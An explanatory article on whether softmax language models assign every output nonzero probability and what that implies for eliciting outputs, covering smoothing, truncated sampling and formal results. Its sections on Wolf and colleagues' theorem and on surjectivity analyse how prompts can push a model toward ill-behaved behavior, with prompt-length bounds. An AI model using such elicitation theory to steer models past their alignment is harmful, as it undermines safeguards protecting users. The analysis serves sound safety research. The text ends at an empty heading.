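# Does every output of a language model have nonzero probability, and can it therefore be elicited?

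## What does it mean that a language model gives every output a nonzero probability?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each unit of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots write their answers this way, one unit at a time. In nearly all of these models, the last step is a formula called the softmax, which never returns zero, so every unit has a nonzero probability of coming next and every finite string of units has a nonzero probability of being the output. People often draw a much stronger conclusion from this, that somebody can elicit any output with the right prompt or enough tries.

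The claim that every output of a language model has nonzero probability has a one-line proof. Whether every output can therefore be elicited depends on what "output" and "elicit" mean, and people can easily switch between several meanings without noticing.

### From logits to the probability of a string

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are units drawn from a fixed, finite vocabulary V. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2023) gives the example "She sells seashells by the seashore." This sentence has eleven tokens, three of which ("seas", "hell" and "s") make up "seashells".

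The prompt is the text that the model continues. In a chat product, it usually opens with a system prompt, which the operator writes and the user cannot remove. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt as "silently prepended to any user text".

From the prompt and whatever it has generated so far, the network computes one real number for each token in V. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they don't sum to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

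p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_|V|)]

The formula always gives a positive probability, because exp(z) is greater than zero for every finite z and dividing a positive number by a finite sum of positive numbers gives a positive result. This proof doesn't depend on anything about language, the training data or the prompt. The set of outputs with probability above zero is called the support, and a model has full support when that set contains every output.

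If a vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits 5, 3, 0 and −10, their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 1 and 0.000045, which add up to about 169.5. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.8756, 0.1185, 0.0059 and 0.00000027. Only the gaps between logits affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to all four logits changes nothing. The gap of 15 between the first and last logits makes the last token about 3.3 million times less likely than the first, and it would be drawn about once in 3.7 million samples.

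Most systems also have a temperature setting, τ, and divide every logit by τ before applying the softmax. At τ = 0.5 every gap between logits doubles, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities, while at τ = 2 every gap halves.

| Logit | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.876 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.1185 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.0059 | 0.000045 |
| −10 | 0.00038 | 0.00000027 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

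So temperature moves the last token's probability across ten orders of magnitude but never to zero. Published examples can suggest otherwise because they round. Jurafsky and Martin work through four words with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and at τ = 0.1 they print the last two probabilities as 0, rounded to two decimals. The formula gives about 0.000016 and 0.00000004.

The remaining step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin state the premise in passing when they write that a sampler favors the likely tokens but "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances".

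For a whole string, the chain rule multiplies the steps together. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the output, then

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The last token, yₙ, is a special marker for the end of the text. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, points out that without this marker, the probabilities of the strings of each length would sum to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. With the marker included, the probability of any finite string of tokens is a product of positive numbers, so it is above zero after every prompt.

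### Why older models had zeros

None of this has to be true of a language model. The most widely used models at the time of Chen's thesis were n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it followed the previous one or two words in some body of text, and that count can be zero.

Chen shows it with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "she read a book by Cher". His model predicts each word from the one before it. One sentence in three starts with "John", "read" always follows "John", "a" follows "read" two times in three, "book" follows "a" half the time, and "book" ends the sentence half the time. Multiplying these gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06. But "Moby read a book" gets exactly 0 because "read" never follows "Moby" in training, even though the sentence is possible.

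Larger collections of text do not fix this. In *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, the training text is the whole of Shakespeare, with 29,066 different words. After "It cannot be", a model that predicts each word from the previous three gives six words a nonzero probability and the other 29,060 a probability of zero.

Speech recognizers of that era multiplied the probability of the sound given a sentence by the probability of the sentence itself, and chose the sentence with the largest product. They could therefore never choose a sentence whose own probability was zero, however clearly the speaker had pronounced it. Zeros also broke perplexity, the standard measure of model quality. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability of a test text, averaged per token, so a single unseen word sequence in the text made the calculation divide by zero.

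Engineers fixed this with smoothing, a family of methods that move a little probability from sequences in the training text to sequences that aren't in it. The crudest method adds one to every count. In Chen's example, that raises the probability of "Moby read a book" from 0 to about 0.00003 and lowers that of "John read a book" from 0.06 to about 0.0001. Engineers chose to smooth their models, and they could argue about which method worked best, as much of Chen's thesis does.

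A softmax gives every token a positive probability because the exponential function never equals zero, so there is "no need for smoothing" (*On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, 2019). This is true for any weights, so even an untrained network with random weights gives every output a positive probability. Suppose a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be written in tokens. Every softmax model, including the untrained one, then gives that proof a positive probability, so the positive probability is no evidence that anything in the weights has to do with the proof.

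Training discourages a language model from giving any word a probability very close to zero, as Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. The loss on each word in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. A model that nearly rules out a word incurs a large loss if the word then appears, so it learns to leave some probability on every word. They propose treating a neural language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a small share of nearly uniform noise. They call this an idealized assumption, and nobody can observe the two parts separately. If the noise had a share of 0.2 and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, each token would get about 0.000004 from noise alone. If the mixture is a good description, much of a model's ability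 to output "anything" comes from the same kind of uninformative smoothing that engineers used to add to n-gram counts by hand.

Each odd token is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and Jurafsky and Martin note that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. Many systems therefore use truncated sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing one.

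### A string is not a behavior

Suppose a chatbot answers an ordinary question in 200 tokens, and each token had a probability of 0.5 when the sampler drew it. The probability of that exact answer was 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Since an ordinary answer can be this improbable, a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰ alone doesn't mean that an output won't occur.

A chatbot can reliably give a good answer even though each particular good answer is very improbable, because there are so many of them. Suppose each of the 200 positions had exactly two acceptable tokens, each with probability 0.5, and every path through them gave a good answer. There would then be 2²⁰⁰ good answers, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, each with a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰. Their probabilities would add up to 1, so the chatbot would be certain to give one of them.

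A behavior is a set of outputs that share a property, such as answering correctly, refusing, or revealing a password. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the set. One string's probability is a lower bound on that sum but gives little other information about it. A string's probability shrinks as the string gets longer, which is why people compare models using per-token measures like perplexity. The 200-token answer has a low perplexity of 2, yet its probability is only about 10⁻⁶⁰. That is still far above average for a string of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens, so their average probability is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰.

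Even a fixed piece of text corresponds to a set of token sequences. A tokenizer splits "seashells" in one standard way, but the model could also write it letter by letter, and the reader would see the same word. Under a softmax, these non-standard tokenizations also have positive, though typically small, probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) observes. The probability of the visible text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations.

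Which strings count as a given behavior is harder to settle. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), which deals with reading a model's beliefs off its token probabilities, discusses whether a string like "probably heads" should count toward heads when the question was about a coin toss. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, and they accept that the classifier has to come from outside the text, ultimately from human judgment. Estimating how likely a model is to do something harmful requires the same kind of judgment, because the softmax gives probabilities only for strings, and a person has to decide which strings count as harmful.

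Whether a positive probability means that a target can be elicited depends on whether the target is an exact string or a behavior. Only one text matches an exact string, such as a particular 200-character password, so paraphrases don't add to its probability. A behavior like rudeness can appear in an enormous number of different outputs, so it may be common even though each of those outputs is extremely rare.

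### Two ways to reach an output

"Reachable" has at least two meanings in this area.

The weaker one is sampling reachability, which means that an output has probability above zero for a given prompt and decoder. If the decoder samples from the full softmax, every output is reachable from every prompt. Under greedy decoding, exactly one output per prompt is reachable, even though the softmax still gives every token a nonzero probability.

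When people talk about eliciting an output, they usually care about prompt reachability. An output is reachable in this sense if the user can choose an allowed prompt that makes it probable or makes it the greedy output.

A model can give every output a nonzero probability even if no prompt can make some of those outputs likely. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and always produces the logits 5, 3, 0 and −10 for its four tokens. It has full support after every prompt, but the fourth token has a probability of 0.00000027 whatever the user types. We expect prompts to work on real models because those models respond strongly to their prompts, not because the softmax always gives positive probabilities.

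A more realistic case comes from the geometry of the output layer. Many models compute a token's logit as the dot product of two vectors, one representing the text so far and the other belonging to the token. If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so at least one of those tokens always scores at least as high. The token's probability is never zero, so sampling can produce it after any prompt, but no prompt can raise its probability above one half or make it the clear greedy choice. *Stolen Probability* (2020) gives the effect its name and reports that it was relatively common in smaller neural language models. That finding doesn't settle how often the problem occurs in large models, and the argument applies only when the logit is a plain dot product with no separate offset for each token.

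### Positive is not the same as above a bound

In the definition of prompt reachability, "probable" needs a threshold, θ, which is the lowest probability at which an output counts as reachable for the purpose at hand. The fourth token in the toy example is reachable at θ = 10⁻⁷ but not at θ = 10⁻⁶.

Soatto and colleagues define a reachable set, which contains every sentence the model could generate, and a θ-reachable set, which contains only those with probability at least θ. They remark that at a high enough temperature every random sequence of tokens is possible in principle, though some have an "exponentially vanishingly small probability". (With a softmax and exact arithmetic, any temperature above zero is enough.) They call a model "controllable" only if it meets a much stronger condition, that every meaningful sentence has some starting input that makes that sentence almost certain,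 with θ close to 1. They need further assumptions about the model to show that it meets this condition.

Having nonzero probability is a much weaker condition than having a probability above some fixed positive bound. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all complete outputs add up to at most 1. So at most 100 outputs can have a probability of 0.01 or higher, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or higher. For any positive bound, all but finitely many strings fall below it, even though they all have nonzero probability.

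Full support can also make a definition useless. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), which studies translation without parallel texts, defines a candidate translator as implausible if too much of its output has probability zero under a model of the target language. A softmax model gives nothing probability zero, so every candidate counts as plausible and the resulting guarantee is meaningless. The paper therefore replaces "zero" with "at most κ" for a chosen bound κ. Anyone who asks whether a language model "can" produce something also has to choose a probability threshold and justify it.

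All of this assumes exact arithmetic, a sampler that draws from the full softmax, and a user who can write any prompt of any length. In deployed systems, samplers discard unlikely tokens, computers store numbers with finite precision, prompts have a maximum length, and the operator fixes part of the prompt.

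## Which theorems rely on this premise, and what do they assume beyond it?

A model that ignores its prompt, like the four-token example with fixed logits, has full support, but no prompt can raise the probability of any of its outputs. Full support therefore implies sampling reachability but not prompt reachability.

A model that responds only weakly to its prompt has nearly the same problem. If a prompt can move each logit by at most 1 in either direction, it can multiply a token's probability by at most e², or about 7.4. A token with a probability of one in a billion would then stay below one in a hundred million under any prompt. The weights, not the softmax, determine how far prompts can move the logits.

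So any theorem that ends with "some prompt elicits this output" needs an extra assumption about how the model responds to prompts.

### Controllability by hypothesis

Soatto and colleagues assume little beyond the softmax premise. They treat generation as a random walk that can reach every token given enough time. They add that, at a high enough temperature, the map from one context state to the next is surjective, meaning that every possible next state can be reached from at least one current state.

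They soon stop relying on the premise that every output has nonzero probability. They call the probability of some random strings "effectively zero" and restrict the rest of the analysis to meaningful sentences. They define a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it by cutting up, completing and joining text from the Internet. This excludes nearly all strings of tokens, because they are gibberish.

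They call a model well-trained if, for some θ above zero, every string with a probability of at least θ is meaningful. They then say that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with nonzero probability. That is true of a softmax model, but it doesn't follow from the definition, which keeps gibberish below θ but sets no minimum probability for meaningful sentences. Even an untrained network with nearly uniform probabilities meets the definition, because no string reaches a threshold of θ = 0.5.

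Controllability, where some input makes the sentence almost certain, requires much more than nonzero probability. Soatto and colleagues postulate that every sentence the model generates has at least one input that leads to it, because searching through all inputs is impossible in practice. Their theorems relate properties of the next-token map to control over the last few tokens of the context. One shows that this control requires the map to be surjective.

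The other theorem guarantees control under an extremely strong condition. There must be a certain position in the context where, with everything else held fixed, each choice of token produces a different next token, and together these choices produce every token in the vocabulary. This must hold whatever the rest of the context is. Taken literally, this means that changing one word in a long conversation could make the next token anything at all. Ordinary language models don't behave like this, since most one-word changes leave the most likely next token unchanged. The theorem may be correct, but its assumption is about as hard to believe as its conclusion. Soatto and colleagues call the paper a provisional first attempt and say that its conclusions depend on whether the assumptions apply.

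### A mixture that a prompt can reweight

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) makes the more ambitious claim that, within its framework, prompts can trigger "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", where "finite" means above zero. The paper's definitions show that this result doesn't prove that prompts can elicit every behavior, even though a softmax gives every behavior a probability above zero.

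Their framework gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some quality such as politeness. It then measures a model by the average score of its next sentence. This average can express the probability of a behavior. For example, if rude sentences score −1 and all others +1, an average of −0.7 means that the next sentence is rude 85% of the time.

They write the model's distribution P, before any prompt, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

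P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α can be tiny. The formula applies to the probabilities of whole texts, not to each sentence separately. It describes a program that makes one random draw at the start, picking P₋ with probability α, and then takes every sentence of the text from the part it drew.

A prompt s is the beginning of such a text, so it is evidence about which part the program picked. By Bayes' rule, the weight of P₋ after the prompt is

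w(s) = αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

and the next sentence comes from P₋ with probability w(s). If the prompt is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, then w(s) can be close to 1 even though α was tiny.

The theorem needs two more conditions. First, P₋ must be β-distinguishable from P₊. In text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than β. (That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) Second, the average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.

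Under these conditions, Theorem 1 guarantees that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of length

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural and the length is in sentences.

In the proof, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than nβ over n-sentence texts s drawn from P₋, so at least one such text has a value above nβ. If nβ is far enough above log 1/α, the weight of P₋ after that text is close to 1. The model's average score is then within ε of the score of P₋, which is at most γ.

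Suppose β = 10 and log 1/α = 24, so α is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If a text gains exactly β per sentence, each sentence multiplies the odds on P₋ by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on P₋ | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.998 |

For ε = 0.1, the formula gives (24 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.8 sentences. A β of 10 requires P₋ to give each token in a 20-token sentence only about 1.65 times the probability that P₊ gives it.

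The guaranteed prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad part rarer increases it only slowly. If α were 10⁻⁴³⁴, the length would still be only about 100 sentences. Generating n answers and keeping the one with the best score adds (log n)/β sentences, which is 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand answers. Lowering β has a much larger effect, and with α unchanged, β = 0.01 brings the guaranteed length to about 2,800 sentences. These lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter prompt may exist.

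### What a positive probability leaves out

Any distribution P is a mixture, if only because both parts can equal P itself. Wolf and colleagues instead argue that a language model is always a mixture because its training text came from many sources. Their theorem depends on its other conditions, which a positive probability doesn't guarantee.

Two programs that write sentences illustrate this. Both use a rude source, whose sentences are practically always rude, and a polite source, which produces one rude sentence in a trillion. Both sources produce the same rude sentences in the same relative proportions. The one-draw program picks a source at the start, choosing the rude one with probability 10⁻⁸, and keeps it for the whole text. The redrawing program picks again before every sentence, with the same probabilities.

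Every possible first sentence has exactly the same probability in both programs. If the prompt is one rude sentence, the odds on the rude source in the one-draw program rise from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁴, and the next sentence is rude with probability 0.9999. In the redrawing program, that probability is 10⁻⁸ after this or any other prompt. The probabilities of first sentences therefore don't determine whether a prompt can elicit rudeness.

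The theorem gives no usable prompt for the redrawing program, even if P₋ contains only texts in which every sentence is rude. For texts of 100 sentences, α is then 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, and each rude sentence in the prompt raises the odds of P₋ by a factor of about 10⁸. The theorem therefore requires a prompt of more than 100 sentences, which is longer than the whole text.

Which program a real language model resembles probably depends on the behavior. Someone who is rude in one forum post tends to be rude in the next, so a model trained on forums should predict that rudeness will continue. In Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing picture, the nearly uniform noise is added separately at each token, so a run of noise doesn't make further noise more likely. Theorem 1 doesn't cover outputs that have positive probability only because of that noise, such as a random password that appears nowhere in the training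 text.

The condition on γ is also demanding. P₋ has to keep its bad average after every prompt, including a polite question about a recipe, so a source that is rude only in arguments doesn't qualify. The proof uses the condition for only one prompt, so a weaker version would be enough. Wolf and colleagues also relax β-distinguishability by allowing the difference between the parts to shrink slowly as the prompt gets longer. The accumulated evidence must still exceed log 1/α. If it levels off far below that, no prompt gives P₋ much weight.

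### Are the assumptions true of real models?

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30, which puts α between about 10⁻¹³ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and that β lies between 5 and 20. They tested the behaviors "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", taken from an existing collection of labeled statements. At ε = 0.1, these estimates give a guaranteed prompt length of about 1.1 to 6.7 sentences. If the estimates are right, a very small α offers little protection.

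They are not measurements of P₋ and P₊, however, because nobody has a natural way to extract such parts from a model. To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat as P₊ and a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the bad behavior as P₋. The divergence between the two models was about 20 per sentence. But a divergence between two separate models doesn't show that either contains the other. If a chatbot ignored its prompt, comparing it with a copy fine-tuned to be rude would still give a sizable β, even though no prompt has any effect on the original.

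Another of their experiments is better evidence. In it, the divergence between the ill-behaved copy and the chat model fell as a prompt of ill-behaved text got longer. A line fitted to the first three sentences put (log 1/α)/β at about 3 sentences, close to the prompt length at which the chat model's own answers turned bad. A model that ignores its prompt couldn't produce this result, so the experiment supports the idea that Llama 2 responds to prompts roughly as a mixture would.

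It doesn't make α and β much more precise. Here the unmodified chat model represents the whole mixture P, whereas in the estimate of β it represented P₊. In the theory, P should approach P₋ as such a prompt gets longer while P₊ should stay far from P₋, so the same model can't really represent both. Wolf and colleagues describe the fitted values as approximations.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture from their experiments that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards answers people prefer, may make bad behavior both rarer and easier to tell apart from good behavior. The estimated β was about five times smaller for a model without this training. If the training lowered α from one in 3,000 to one in 26 billion and raised β from 2 to 10, the behavior would be about nine million times rarer without a prompt, yet the guaranteed prompt length at ε = 0.1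 would fall from 5.8 sentences to 2.8. They leave the conjecture open, and their data are too limited to settle it.

Theorem 1 also covers only the next sentence. Covering longer outputs would require scoring whole paragraphs, with different values of α and β. Other theorems in the paper extend the result to prompts with a fixed opening and to conversations.

### Networks that can produce every vector

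Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) make no assumption about sources of text. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, they treat a trained network as a deterministic function and ask whether it is surjective.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The logits come from the vectors that leave the last layer. In many modern transformers, each part of a layer computes

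g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its length stays within a fixed bound. The function f contains the learned computation, and the layer adds x to its output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f, which means that every vector y is the output of g for some input x.

The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. Let g(x) = x + b(x), where b is continuous and always lies between −3 and 3, and suppose we want an x for which g(x) = 10. Then g(7) is at most 10 and g(13) is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere from x = 7 to x = 13.

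For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. Because LN(x) is bounded, the length of f(LN(x)) is at most some number M. For a target y, define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). F maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself, so some point x* satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Rearranging gives g(x*) = y.

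Software normally adds a tiny constant to the denominator in LN to avoid dividing by zero. Jiang and Haghtalab leave it out for simplicity and say that this doesn't affect the proofs, but this proof works only with the constant. Without it, LN is undefined where all entries of x are equal, and F is not continuous on the whole ball. The layer x + LN(x), with no learned scale or shift, would then never output the zero vector.

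A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the whole stack of layers can produce any list of final vectors, whether its weights are random or trained. This requires each layer to add its input x back to its output. Without that step, softmax attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, is not surjective for a substantial share of possible weights.

Unlike full support, surjectivity can imply results about greedy decoding. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that, for any chosen token, some input makes the final vector a very large multiple of that token's vector, which drives the token's probability toward 1. The probability doesn't approach 1 for the tokens that *Stolen Probability* describes, because no final vector can make them the clear greedy choice. The argument works if the token vectors are all different and have equal length. Some transformers,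 including GPT-2, normalize again after the last layer. That limits the length of the final vector, so no token's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1.

### What is lost when the input must be text

The x* in the proof can be any vector, whereas a chatbot user can only choose tokens, each of which has a fixed vector. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows only finitely many prompts of 1,000 tokens (about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹), while the possible input vectors form a continuum. The input that Brouwer's theorem supplies will almost never correspond to a piece of text.

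Generation adds another difficulty, because the theorem covers models that turn a whole list of input vectors into a list of output vectors at once, while a chatbot has to feed each token it generates back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge both difficulties and say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks that use text prompts. The theorems apply more directly to image generators that turn a vector of random noise into a picture by deterministic steps, because the input there is a continuous vector.

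The gaps also don't show that text prompts fail. To elicit a token under greedy decoding, a prompt only needs to produce a final vector somewhere in the region where that token has the highest logit. The theorem doesn't establish whether any text prompt does so.

Jiang and Haghtalab also tried this on GPT-2. They found an input for which the last layer decodes to a 38-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The sentence can't have been in the training data, so it must have come from the input rather than the weights. They point out that the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, is also surjective. A program that repeats its input can output a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if the user supplies the proof.

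The opposite result holds for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, the vectors inside the network, while the model is running. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt could have produced the same activations.

For a given pair of prompts, the proof uses the distance between the steered activation from one and the ordinary activation from the other. If the network is built from suitably smooth functions, this distance is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, so randomly initialized weights have probability zero of falling in that set. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that the distance is zero for at least one pair is also zero. An earlier result, that ordinary training preserves this kind of separation, extends the argument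 to trained models.

The proof covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the activations match at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

This is compatible with surjectivity over continuous inputs. Some list of input vectors may well produce the steered activations, but that list almost surely doesn't correspond to any text.

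Mishra and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly, writing that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems establish only that steered activations never exactly equal those produced by a real prompt, and equal outputs don't require equal activations. They start from a proof that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, yet "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is two plus two?" get the same answer from any competent chatbot. A text prompt could likewise produce a steered model's output through different activations.

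The theorems also don't rule out near matches. A real number drawn at random from an interval is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the activations they produce can't come arbitrarily close to every activation. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close they do come and what effect storing a network's numbers at low precision has.

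## What do top-k, nucleus and related rules set to zero?

Truncated sampling often sets nearly the whole vocabulary to exactly zero, even though the softmax gave every token a positive probability.

Every truncation rule chooses an allowed set A, which can change at each step, and then renormalizes. This means dividing each allowed token's probability by the total probability of the set, so that the results sum to 1:

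q(token) = p(token) / Z if the token is in A, and q(token) = 0 otherwise

Here p is the softmax probability and Z is the sum of p over A. The rules differ in how they choose A.

### Four ways to choose the allowed set

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define four common rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
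- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling, which comes from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.
- ε-sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed number ε.

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B. Top-p with p = 0.9 also needs C, because A and B together only reach 0.85. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 has a cutoff of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, so D survives as well. ε-sampling with ε = 0.05 happens to keep the same three tokens as top-p. (Real systems use a much smaller ε, because their vocabularies are much larger.)

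| Token | Softmax | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.632 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in this table are exact, not rounded. Without truncation, E would come up about once in a hundred draws, but under any of these four settings it never comes up, no matter how many times someone samples.

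### Temperature before or after truncation

The table assumes a temperature of 1. At any other temperature, the result can also depend on whether the software applies temperature before or after the truncation rule.

At τ = 2, the five probabilities become 0.410, 0.264, 0.167, 0.106 and 0.053. A, B and C add up to only 0.841, so top-p keeps D too. At τ = 0.5, A and B alone add up to 0.973, so top-p drops C.

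| Rule | Truncation first, any τ | τ = 0.5 first | τ = 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Min-p, 0.05 | A, B, C, D | A, B | all five |
| ε = 0.05 | A, B, C | A, B | all five |

With top-p at temperature τ = 2, token D has a probability of 0.112 if temperature is applied before truncation and exactly 0 if it is applied after. Someone who knows only that a system uses "top-p 0.9" can't work out which tokens are possible.

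Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp truncates first, as Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. They also recorded how many tokens were allowed at each step while ten models wrote long texts, with temperature applied first. For top-p 0.9, the median was 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. For min-p with a fraction of 0.1, it rose only from 1 to 14.

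At temperature 1, top-p 0.9 typically left one or two tokens possible and set the probability of every other token to zero. At temperature 2, the same setting removed far fewer tokens.

A few rules keep the same set of tokens at every temperature. Top-k does because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit, and temperature scales the standard deviation and the gaps between logits by the same factor. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes sorting the logits and looking for the steepest drop relative to their overall range, with more weight on drops near the top. Temperature scales the drops and the range equally, so it doesn't change which drop is chosen.

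### Why remove tokens at all?

Suppose E is a nonsensical continuation, and each token in a 200-token answer has the same 1% chance of being like it. Then about 87% of answers contain at least one such token.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, argues that the low-probability tail of a model's distribution is unreliable and that decoders should cut it off. Always searching for the most probable text is a poor alternative because it tends to produce bland or repetitive output.

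Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and nearly uniform noise. They see truncation as "desmoothing", an attempt to remove that noise. Ideally, truncation would allow exactly the words that have nonzero probability in the true distribution.

They illustrate the effect of the noise with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Its text is locally coherent without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing it becomes a jumble as soon as the sampler draws a word that never followed the previous four in training. The new context never appeared in training either, so the model's next prediction comes only from the noise.

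Hewitt and colleagues derive two principles from the mixture. A rule shouldn't remove a word with a high probability, and when every word has a low probability, it should remove only words that are improbable relative to the rest.

Top-p breaks the principle that words with high probability should be kept. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other word. It can remove a word with a probability of 4%, which is very high for a vocabulary of 50,000. ε-sampling, which removes words with probability below ε, can remove too many when many words are plausible. After "The", top-p with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand words, and ε would have to be impractically small to do the same. If 10,000 words each had a probability of 0.0001, ε = 0.0009 would remove them all. When no word passes the threshold, Li and colleagues' definition takes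 the most probable one, so sampling becomes greedy where the model is least certain.

η-sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues propose instead, lowers the cutoff when the distribution is spread out. The cutoff is the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−h), where h is the entropy, a measure of that spread. For 10,000 equally likely words, exp(−h) is 0.0001, and ε = 0.0009 gives a cutoff of 0.000003. All 10,000 words survive.

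Truncation matters most at high temperatures, at least for accuracy. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared truncation rules with plain sampling on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On six models whose accuracy held up as temperature rose, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest observed gain was 3.3 percentage points, although the data don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Roush and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-9B on 50 GitHub issues. At temperature 1, the agent resolved 46% of the issues both with top-p 0.9 and with no truncation. At 1.5, it resolved none with either setting, but 48% with min-p.

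An operator can therefore sample from the full softmax at an ordinary temperature, where every token has nonzero probability, and still have a useful system. Allowing only one or two tokens is also realistic.

### What a threshold can guarantee

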